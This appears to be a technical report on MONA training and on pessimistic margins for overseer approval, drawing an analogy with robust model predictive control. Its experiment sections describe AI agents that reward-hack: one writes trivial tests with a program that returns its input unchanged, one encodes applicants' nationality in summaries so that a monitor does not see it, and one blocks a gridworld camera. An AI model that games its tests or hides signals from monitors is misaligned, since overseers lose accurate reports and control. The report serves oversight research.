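A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent with a horizon of one takes the first path and earns 91. An agent with a horizon of two compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and earns −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these totals to explain why they can't prove that a shorter horizon rules out a particular class of hacks. A short-sighted agent can take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to score well, and then it needs to look only a few steps ahead to finish the hack.

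### The comparison with MPC

The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows.

| MPC | MONA with horizon M | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage cost | Immediate reward, with the sign reversed | The agent may influence how the reward is measured |
| Horizon N | M | Engineers lengthen N for performance, and MONA's developers shorten M for safety |
| Terminal cost F | Approval for the last action, with the sign reversed | F is a fixed function of the state, and approval is a judgement about an action |
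| Nominal model | None | The agent learns from sampled episodes |
| New plan at every step | A trained policy | The policy doesn't have to compute a plan |
| Limits on states and actions | None | Safety has to come from the objective |
| Terminal set and safe controller | None | Nobody has shown that the agent can continue safely |
| Disturbance set and error feedback law | None | There is nothing from which to compute a tube |

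The first three rows correspond closely enough for some intuition to transfer, but MPC's guarantees depend on the other rows, where the correspondence fails.

**Approval need not satisfy the descent condition.** In terms of rewards, this condition requires a known policy κ such that, in every state where a plan can end,

r(s, κ(s)) + γg(s⁺) ≥ g(s),

where s⁺ is the next state under κ. It ensures that g(s) never exceeds what κ can earn from s.

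The condition does hold in two ideal cases that Farquhar and colleagues analyse. If g is the exact value of an optimal policy, the one-step agent behaves optimally. If g is the exact value of a weaker expert's policy, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from every state. It can do better because it chooses the best first action and assumes the expert's policy only for the steps after that.

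An overseer's guesses, however, may not match the value of any policy. Suppose the overseer values a half-finished program at 10, but no way of continuing it earns more than 4. Then the condition must fail somewhere, since otherwise 10 would be achievable. The agent will prefer this program to a finished one worth 6, and the training does not check whether any policy can earn 10.

**No known feedback law shrinks an agent's mistakes.** For the balancing robot, Fici and colleagues chose a contraction rate and searched by computer for a gain that achieves it. They could do this because they had equations for how an error changes from one step to the next.

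The closest equivalent in MONA is that the overseer sees the new situation before scoring the next action. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, describes an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu instead of the booking link. At the next step the overseer should approve going back, and then the right link, so the agent wastes a few clicks but still books the table.

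This argument is reasonable when mistakes are independent and reversible. But if the overseer misunderstands the website, the same mistake can occur at every step, and if the agent has sent an email or deleted a file, the action may be impossible to undo. Nobody has shown that an overseer's corrections reduce the effect of a mistake by a fixed factor per step, as K does in the tank.

Nobody has a bound on the error in the overseer's approval. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) builds its guarantee for a learning controller from the same parts as an ordinary tube: a known error set, a gain K and a robustly invariant terminal set. Engineers can estimate the error set for a pump by comparing predictions with measurements. Doing the same for approval would require the true long-term value of an action, which the overseer doesn't know and MONA keeps out of the training signal.

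**The later steps come from a policy that is still in training.** An MPC optimiser chooses all the actions in its plan together, for the same objective. When MONA counts rewards over more than one step (M > 1), the reward for the first action also depends on the agent's later actions, which training is still changing. With M = 2, for example, the agent's action at step i is trained on the rewards at steps i and i + 1. But its action at step i + 1 is trained partly on the reward at step i + 2, so that reward affects which action is best at step i, even though it lies beyond that action's horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence, which is absent when M = 1, to be less harmful than optimising all the rewards directly, but they find its effects hard to predict.

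The gridworld agent is closer to MPC in this respect. It uses value iteration, an exact calculation that works backwards from the end of the horizon, so the later actions in its calculation are chosen to optimize the same M-step objective as the first.

The analogy with MPC is this report's own, and there seems to be no published proposal to apply tubes to approval, though a few works come close. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment needs formal control theory, including robust control, at every layer from computer hardware to public policy. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a robot learns a safety limit for its MPC controller from people who indicate only the direction in which it should correct its movement. The method either succeeds within a known number of corrections or reports that it can't represent the true limit. This guarantee applies to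 learning the limit and doesn't bound the error in an estimate of future value.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) comes closest to constraint tightening. It trains a language model to be helpful while a second learned model scores harm, and makes the limit on harm stricter than necessary during training. The finished model must then pass a statistical safety test. This puts a margin on a learned judgement, but no feedback law or invariant set determines the size of the margin.

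### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments designed to make multi-step hacking possible and easy to observe. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, in two-step tasks. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the reward at the second.

**Writing tests and code.** The first task works like the example with trivial tests. The agent received a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. There were 649 training problems and 500 evaluation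 problems, each with ten to twenty separate tests that the agent never saw.

The underlying model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer and relied on training to improve the results. They believe the prompt subtly affected what the agent tried.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was hacking strongly. For a problem that required a sorted list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The program passed every test and was shorter than a correct solution. Later it often wrote programs that returned a constant.

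The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on the hidden tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. They confirmed that the MONA agent also tried hacking strategies during training but did not learn to prefer them.

In transcripts from partway through training, the MONA agent's tests covered more unusual cases than the other agent's, and some of their expected answers were wrong. Because the overseer scored only correctness and validity, easy tests were a safer way to score highly, even under MONA. With more optimisation, the agent might have learned to write easy tests for that reason alone. This would be single-step hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent.

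Farquhar and colleagues observed another single-step hack, in which the agent sometimes wrote a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code kept this from increasing the agent's reward.

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

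With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than this while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to pass the information from the first step to the second in a hidden form. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, and the agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score. These results come from five random seeds per method.

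The researchers also tested whether the hidden signal needed both steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting it decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the summaries alone were steering the decision. By the end of training, the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had also learned to read its own signal.

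The approval was crude in both tasks. It did not account for test coverage in the first and was little more than the monitor's penalty in the second. MONA still produced useful agents, but the tasks had only two steps, so the agents needed little guidance about the future.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which ordinary training and MONA led to the same behavior. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect the cause was their learning setup, which was more complicated than in the other tasks. Whatever the cause, ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack that would earn more reward, and when it doesn't, there is no hack for MONA to prevent.

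### Noisy approval needs a longer horizon

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small gridworld that allows longer horizons. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and -0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should earn only one reward of 1. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

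The researchers computed the best policy under a second reward that penalises the additional box, and used that policy's value function as the approval. The overseer in this experiment therefore already knows what good behaviour is. To imitate a less reliable overseer, the researchers added zero-mean Gaussian noise.

With exact approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. When approval was noisy, a short-sighted agent often failed to finish the task. A longer horizon helped by letting the agent see the reward directly, but if the horizon was too long, the agent also learned to block the camera.

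Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and the hack, blocking the camera, takes 12. Without any approval, an agent with a horizon below 5 steps accounts only for the cost of moving. With a horizon of 5 to 11, it pursues the intended solution for a reward of 1. With a horizon of 12 or more, it can earn almost 2 by blocking the camera. Exact approval guides the agent even with a horizon of 1, so the horizon can stay well below 12. The less accurate the approval is, the closer to 12 the horizon has to be.

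Farquhar and colleagues found a usable horizon even with large noise, but they knew which behaviour was the hack and could try every horizon. In a real application nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so developers would have to guess cautiously. Longer horizons became safe when the researchers made the camera harder to block, requiring up to three boxes. Changing the grid size made little difference because it lengthened both the intended solution and the hack.

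Setting the approval to zero led to less hacking than adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, which is almost as large as the reward for a box. With zero approval, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. So the short horizon prevents the hacking, and approval makes up for the ability the agent loses by planning over fewer steps.

These results complicate the advice from control theory to use a longer horizon, which gives errors in the terminal cost less weight. That helps if the stage cost is right, but in Camera Dropbox the immediate reward is also wrong, because the agent is rewarded for the second box, and a longer horizon lets it exploit that error. The noise was also a mild kind of error, since it didn't favour any particular behaviour.

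The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Across ten runs of each method, MONA produced the intended behaviour, while ordinary training produced the hack. They also used MONA to train a network that always hacked. That network unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

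### Approval from a learned model

A real overseer can't compute exact approval, and at scale the approval would probably come from a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the same gridworld, using two simple classifiers. Given the time, state and action, one predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

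| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | PPO steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast but do not show that it holds when the training is repeated independently. Heath ran the third experiment with a horizon of one and trained the classifiers on 512 examples.

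The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it didn't do the task in about 88% of episodes. Its average return was −0.363. An agent that never pushes in a box loses 0.01 at each of 50 steps, or 0.5 in total, so this return is consistent with an agent that usually ran out of time.

The 88-percentage-point gap in performance between exact approval (99.9%) and learned approval (11.9%) could be due to the type of approval or the amount of training, because the agent with exact approval trained for roughly 650 times as many steps. Running exact approval for 1,536 steps, or learned approval for a million, would help to separate the two explanations. Heath attributes the result mainly to too little training.

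For the same reason, the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes is harder than pushing in one, and an agent that rarely manages the easier task has little chance to learn the harder one. Heath points out that longer training might bring better performance or renewed hacking. No configuration with learned approval returned to strong hacking, but all of them trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, and most used a single random seed.

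The classifiers also learned to recognise hacking from labelled examples, which a real overseer might not have. MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise, so a harder test would train the approval model without any examples of the hack.

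## Putting a margin on the overseer's estimate

For an action a, let ŷ(a) be the overseer's estimated approval and y(a) the true approval, which is the improvement in future prospects that would actually follow. An overseer can act on a value lower than ŷ(a) in case the estimate is too high, just as tube-based MPC plans against stricter limits.

### Thresholds and rankings

The closest counterpart of constraint tightening is a threshold margin. Suppose the agent may take only actions with a true approval of at least c, and the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The overseer then requires ŷ(a) ≥ c + ε, so every action that passes has

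y(a) ≥ ŷ(a) − ε ≥ c.

MONA has no such threshold. Its training favours the highest-scoring action, so a margin has to change the scores. A ranking margin, which researchers call pessimism, scores each action at a lower bound, ŷ(a) − w(a). The width w(a) reflects how uncertain the overseer is about that action.

A uniform margin can work for a threshold, but it cannot change a ranking. With a threshold of c = 5 and three actions estimated at 10, 8 and 6, a margin of ε = 2 excludes the last action. Subtracting 2, or any other constant, from all three scores leaves their order unchanged. A ranking margin therefore has to be wider where the overseer is less certain.

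Suppose the overseer estimates action A at 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and action B at 8 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | A | B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central estimate | 10 | 8 | A |
| Minus 4 for both | 6 | 4 | A |
| Minus one standard deviation | 6 | 7 | B |
| Minus two standard deviations | 2 | 6 | B |

The choice switches from A to B once the margin exceeds two-thirds of a standard deviation.

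A may still be the better choice. If these figures already include everything the overseer knows, and the errors are Gaussian and independent, A has a 69% probability of being better, and its expected approval is 2 higher. Choosing B then trades some expected approval for protection against a bad outcome.

The case for B is stronger if the 10 is a raw score that the agent found by searching. Suppose 100 actions all have a true approval of zero, and the overseer's scores have a standard deviation of 4. The highest score will be about 10 on average, so a score like A's could be pure noise. Or suppose the overseer knows from experience that actions like these have true approvals around 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Combining this with the scores gives estimates of 6 for A and 7.4 for B, so even an overseer who cares only about the average should choose B.

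### What a lower bound guarantees

Suppose the widths are large enough that ŷ(a) is within w(a) of y(a) for every action. Let a\* be the action with the highest true approval and â the one with the highest lower bound. Then

y(â) ≥ ŷ(â) − w(â) ≥ ŷ(a\*) − w(a\*) ≥ y(a\*) − 2w(a\*).

With a ranking margin, the loss is at most twice w(a\*), the overseer's uncertainty about the best action, however little the overseer knows about the others. An agent that follows the central estimate instead picks the action â with the highest ŷ and can lose up to w(a\*) + w(â), and â may be the action the overseer understands least. So with the margin, the overseer needs good evidence about good actions, but not about every bad action the agent might find.

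The lower bounds have to hold for all the actions at once, which requires larger margins. A margin of one standard deviation is too small for about one action in six. By Boole's inequality, a margin of 3.29 standard deviations for each action is enough for all 100 lower bounds to hold with a probability of at least 95%. With that margin, A scores −3.2 and B scores 4.7.

### Measuring the uncertainty

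Most research on such margins concerns reward models, which are trained on people's comparisons to predict how highly they would rate a language model's response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still be a poor target for optimisation. Many remedies replace the predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − λs, where s measures uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. They differ mainly in how they obtain s.

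A statistical confidence bound is the closest to a tube. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a reward that is linear in a list of features φ of the prompt and response. The parameters that fit the n comparisons well enough form an ellipsoid. The lowest reward that any of them gives a response is

r̂ − k√(φᵀSφ/n),

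where S describes the ellipsoid's shape and k depends on the confidence level. This is the same calculation as the margin for an ellipsoidal tube, with uncertain parameters in place of an uncertain state.

They tested the bound with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The reward model was trained on 42,306 comparisons. A version of Mistral 7B answered 805 prompts, and a larger reward model scored the chosen answers. With 128 candidates, answers chosen by the lower bound scored 249.7 on average, against 244.3 for those chosen by the central estimate. Across 20 comparisons of the two methods, which included three variants of best-of-N, the lower bound did better in 17, mostly by less than 3%. Even with the lower bound, the average score fell by about 50 points as the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, about the same drop as with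 the central estimate.

#### Unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar a response is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so they use its squared error as s. They generate up to 512 candidate answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and train the small network only on answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns are for 512 candidates.

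| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. But on its own it did almost as well there as when combined with the reward model's score, and it did better on the other two tests, where adding the score made the choice worse. So these results mostly show the value of choosing typical answers. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format dropped from first place out of 1,000 to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first.

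The penalty measures how unfamiliar a response is, not how far its estimated reward is from the true reward, so r̂ − λs isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true reward. Improving the network can even make the penalty less useful. Yu and colleagues found that larger networks predicted the features more accurately but gave final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. They explain that a network no longer flags unusual responses if it predicts those well too.

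*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines uncertainty in the model with disagreement in people's preferences, and reduces the weight of rewards that are uncertain in both ways. Scaling rewards down needs more care than subtracting a margin, because halving an uncertain reward of −10 gives −5, which makes a bad action look better. To avoid this, either rewards must never be negative or the method must treat penalties separately.

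#### Ensembles and robust scoring

Another common source of s is disagreement among several reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave the same response quite different scores. (An error that all the models share produces no disagreement, so an ensemble can't reveal it.)

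The overseer could score a response by the ensemble's mean, by its minimum, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from distributionally robust scoring. Let p be the distribution of values that the true approval might have. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q and pays for the change:

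score = min over Q of E_Q[y] + KL(Q‖p)/λ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from p that is zero only if they are the same. A larger λ makes changes cheaper for the adversary. The minimum is

−(1/λ) ln E_p[exp(−λy)].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by some δ and leave the variance alone. This costs δ²/(2λσ²), so the score is the minimum of μ − δ + δ²/(2λσ²). The minimum is at δ = λσ², which gives

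μ − λσ²/2.

In the example, A scores 10 − 8λ and B scores 8 − λ/2, so B scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.27. The margin grows with the variance rather than the standard deviation, so A's margin is 16 times B's.

When λ is near zero, the score is the mean. As λ grows, it approaches the lowest value in the ensemble. If the ensemble doesn't look Gaussian, the short formula can go wrong in between. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 10 and the other two give it 0:

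| λ | Exact robust score | Gaussian formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.05 | 7.11 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 |

At λ = 1, the Gaussian formula gives a lower score than every model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default because small ensembles contain too little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. They also show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives μ + λσ²/2, which rewards uncertainty. The choice between adding and subtracting the variance term depends on whether the developer wants to explore uncertain options or avoid overestimating them.

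Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum directly to the language models, without a separate reward model. They split the comparisons into equal parts, train one model on each part, and give each response the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. In a simplified example, one model chooses responses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another with 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The minimums are 0, 0.4 and 0. After rescaling, the combined model always chooses Y, which is neither model's most likely response but is the only one that both models give a probability above zero.

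On a standard set of instructions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way beat its starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier methods against over-optimisation. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. Each result is from the method's best stage of training. The new method's results come from a faster version that combines the models one token at a time, while the proof covers the slower version, for finite lists of prompts and responses. Using more models didn't always improve the results, because each one then learned from less data.

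### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often train a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this stage of training. The objective is E_π[ŷ] − β KL(π‖π₀), where π is the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. This looks different from a margin on the overseer's estimate, but a standard inequality connects them. For any policy π,

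E_π[ŷ − y] ≤ β KL(π‖π₀) + β ln E_π₀[exp((ŷ − y)/β)].

The left side is how much the overseer overestimates the new policy on average. The last term depends only on the overseer's errors under the reference policy, so training can't change it. The penalised objective is therefore a lower bound, up to a constant, on the new policy's true approval.

If the errors under the reference policy are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, choosing the best β for the bound gives

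E_π[ŷ − y] ≤ s√(2 KL(π‖π₀)).

Drawing 100 actions from the reference policy and taking the one with the highest score corresponds to a divergence of about 3.6. With s = 4, the bound on the overestimate is 10.8. In the earlier example with 100 worthless actions, the actual overestimate was about 10, so the bound can be quite tight. But if very large errors aren't rare enough under the reference policy, the last term of the inequality is infinite and the penalty provides no guarantee.

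The usual penalty also treats every departure alike, whether or not the overseer understands the new behaviour. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that penalties on the probability of each token restrict the model too much. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation. They therefore penalise a response's distance from the reference model's responses in that representation, and prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. The language model can then change its wording freely as long as its responses stay close to the reference model's in that representation.

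Banerjee and colleagues weight the penalty by the overseer's uncertainty. Let d(a) be the change in the probability of action a. If the errors are independent, the estimated improvement over the reference policy, the sum of d(a)ŷ(a), has a standard deviation of

√(sum of d(a)²σ(a)²).

Whole policies can be ranked by their estimated improvement over the reference policy, minus a margin proportional to the uncertainty in that estimate. The margin is zero for the reference policy, because its improvement over itself is known to be zero. In a simulated choice among three actions, training on the estimates alone produced a policy worse than the uniform starting policy 39% of the time. Accounting for the variances reduced this to 0.15%.

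They then trained 80 language models with the usual penalty and 80 with a penalty multiplied by the variance, for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the models trained with the usual penalty did worse than the reference, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-weighted penalty. For Mistral 7B, the shares were 36% and 7% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the overseer, but 48% and 41% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average reward was statistically the same with both penalties.

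The setup with Gemini favoured the method. Gemini gave a range for each response, and the researchers drew the training reward at random from that range and defined the true reward as the midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero, and their variance was known exactly. A real overseer would have to estimate the variance, and its errors might all be in the same direction.

#### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, proposed a limit that doesn't require an estimate of the overseer's uncertainty. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work with the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and chooses one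 of these at random in proportion to their original probabilities, instead of simply taking the highest-scoring action.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. For any hidden cost C that is never negative, it follows that

expected C under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected C under the reference policy.

If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 actions. This holds however wrong the scores are, even if the highest scores all belong to disastrous actions. The bound requires only that the expected cost under the reference policy is small, which is plausible if the policy imitates careful people on familiar tasks.

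The guarantee weakens when the agent quantilises every step separately. With q = 10%, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the bound is no use against a ten-step hack. Quantilising whole plans keeps the factor to at most 10, but then the overseer has to judge whole plans, which MONA is designed to avoid.

### Stricter limits on harm

The methods so far change how the overseer ranks actions. Some training methods for language models instead learn separate models of helpfulness and harm, and set a threshold on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the earlier method Safe RLHF as maximising the expected reward for helpfulness while keeping the expected cost, a measure of harm, at or below a threshold d. This constraint includes no margin for error in the cost.

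*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the limit applies to the average cost because a limit on every possible response, though safer, is hard to enforce with neural networks. An average limit of zero would allow, for example, 99 responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds the margin. During training it requires

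average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the threshold and K shrinks as the number of samples grows. The safety test after training uses prompts held back for the purpose and puts an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found".

With an allowed failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials with a small Qwen model returned an unsafe model. If the true rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time. A second experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and five thresholds from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest thresholds, and the method with the margin met all five, though with only one run for each threshold. The margin didn't seem to make the model less useful. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and judged those from the model trained with the margin more helpful than Safe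 RLHF's on 55% and less helpful on 30%.

The statistical test covers only some of the possible errors. If the predicted costs have a standard deviation of 5, then with 4,000 test prompts the 90% confidence bound is only about 0.1 above the measured average. This margin accounts for the limited number of prompts, but the test won't detect it if the cost model itself understates harm by 1 on average. The guarantee also depends on users' prompts resembling those in the test.

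Later methods change what the limit applies to or when it takes effect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates a response.

Nearly all the experiments described here test single responses. The language model writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and the researchers check the score against a known solution or a stronger judge. Setting w(a) for MONA's approval would require measuring errors in estimates of long-run consequences, which these experiments don't do. A margin that works for answers to maths problems is therefore only weak evidence about how well a margin on long-run approval would work.

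### What caution costs

A ranking margin penalises good actions that the overseer doesn't understand. In the example, if the estimates already include all the overseer's knowledge, A is the better action more than two-thirds of the time, but one standard deviation of pessimism always rejects it. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol would probably have scored even worse under pessimism than under ordinary approval. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method with strong theoretical guarantees, because it keeps the chosen responses close to the language model's usual ones and so rejects some unusual responses that are better.

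The loss can persist, because an agent that never takes unfamiliar actions produces no evidence about them. The overseer can study those actions instead. If a week of study reduces A's standard deviation from 4 to 1 and leaves its estimate at 10, A's lower bound rises from 6 to 9 and A beats B. Learning methods for tubes also shrink the margin by collecting data. Study is most worthwhile for actions with a high estimate and a wide margin.

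A threshold margin that is too large can rule out every action. With c = 5 and a highest estimate of 10, any ε above 5 does this. Margins that depend on the action can also rule out every action. A passes with a margin of up to 1.25 standard deviations and B with up to 3, so the 3.29 needed for 95% confidence across 100 actions would exclude both. Reward models can easily be this uncertain. Liu and colleagues give an example of two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18.

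### A fallback action

An overseer needs a counterpart to MPC's terminal set so that the set of permitted actions is never empty. This can be a fallback action that is always permitted, such as doing nothing, asking a person or following a trusted older policy.

A fallback also suggests a natural threshold. Let κ be the fallback policy and V(s) the total future reward that κ would really earn from state s. The advantage of an action is what the agent gains by taking it once and then returning to κ:

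advantage = r + γV(s⁺) − V(s),

where r is the immediate reward and s⁺ the next state. Suppose the overseer can estimate this to within ε. The agent takes an action only if its estimated advantage is at least ε, and otherwise follows κ. The true advantage is then never negative. Because the difference in total reward between the agent and κ is the discounted sum of the advantages along the agent's path, the agent earns at least as much as κ from every state. The permitted set is never empty, since the fallback has an advantage of exactly zero and needs no estimate.

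If the overseer's error exceeds ε by up to η at every step, the agent does at most η/(1 − γ) worse than κ. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, this bound is 10 units of reward.

The methods described above have simpler fallbacks. When the safety test returns "No Solution Found", developers can go back to the base model. Barla and colleagues suggest that their combined model could answer "I do not know" when its members disagree too much. One member generates a response, and the model accepts or rejects it according to the others, so a long run of rejections signals disagreement. In the example with responses X, Y and Z, the model accepts 40% of attempts.

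In both cases the researchers assume the fallback is safe. "No Solution Found" is safe by definition in the safety test's guarantee, whereas control engineers have to prove the equivalent for the terminal set.

When an agent takes many steps, a fallback that was safe at first can also become unsafe. Stopping to ask a person is harmless while the agent is drafting an email, but it may cause harm if the agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database and customers are using both the old and new databases. Before approving an action, the overseer therefore has to check that the fallback would still work afterwards. In the database example, the overseer could require a tested way to restore the old records before the agent moves any of them.

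## When the overseer is biased or can be exploited

A ranking margin works only if the overseer's estimate ŷ(a) lies within w(a) of the true approval y(a). Training makes this harder to ensure because it favours actions with high scores, and an action can score high because the overseer overrates it.

### How choosing turns noise into bias

Suppose an overseer scores n equally good actions, with independent Gaussian errors of mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the top-scored action is the one with the largest error, so its score is almost certainly too high when n is large. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

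The table shows the average overestimate. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for 10 and 100 equally good actions, and the same calculation gives the value for 1,000.

| Actions compared | Overestimate if all are equally good | Overestimate if true values vary as much as the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

The last column is smaller because the top-scored action now owes part of its lead to being better. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) confirms that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If the true values have standard deviation s, the errors have standard deviation e, and m is the value in the middle column, then on average

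overestimate = m · e² / √(s² + e²), real gain over an average action = m · s² / √(s² + e²).

Searching among more actions therefore still helps, but only a little when the errors are large. With s = 1, e = 4 and 100 actions, the overseer overrates the winner by 9.7, and the winner is only 0.6 better than average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula and measures the effect. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of problems. With 16 problems, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 separate problems. With 256 problems, it was 1 to 5 points above. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one that subtracts the expected overestimate,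 but none beat the simple rule over whole runs.

A tube avoids this problem because its margin already covers the worst case at every step. In the tank, that is an inflow of 0.1 in the worst direction, so the level would stay inside the tube even if a controller compared a million plans and picked the one that the inflow harms most. Gaussian errors are unbounded, so the margin has to grow from 3.29 standard deviations for 100 actions to 5.33 for a million. If true approval and the scores both lie between 0 and 10, no error can exceed 10, but a margin of 10 rules out almost every action.

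Training also reacts to earlier scores, so later actions are not a random sample. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves an upper bound on the overestimate that grows only as √(log n). For an adaptive search, the proof requires that the errors on each new action average zero, given everything the search has tried so far. An agent that has learned what the overseer overrates violates this condition.

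### Errors that every reward model shares

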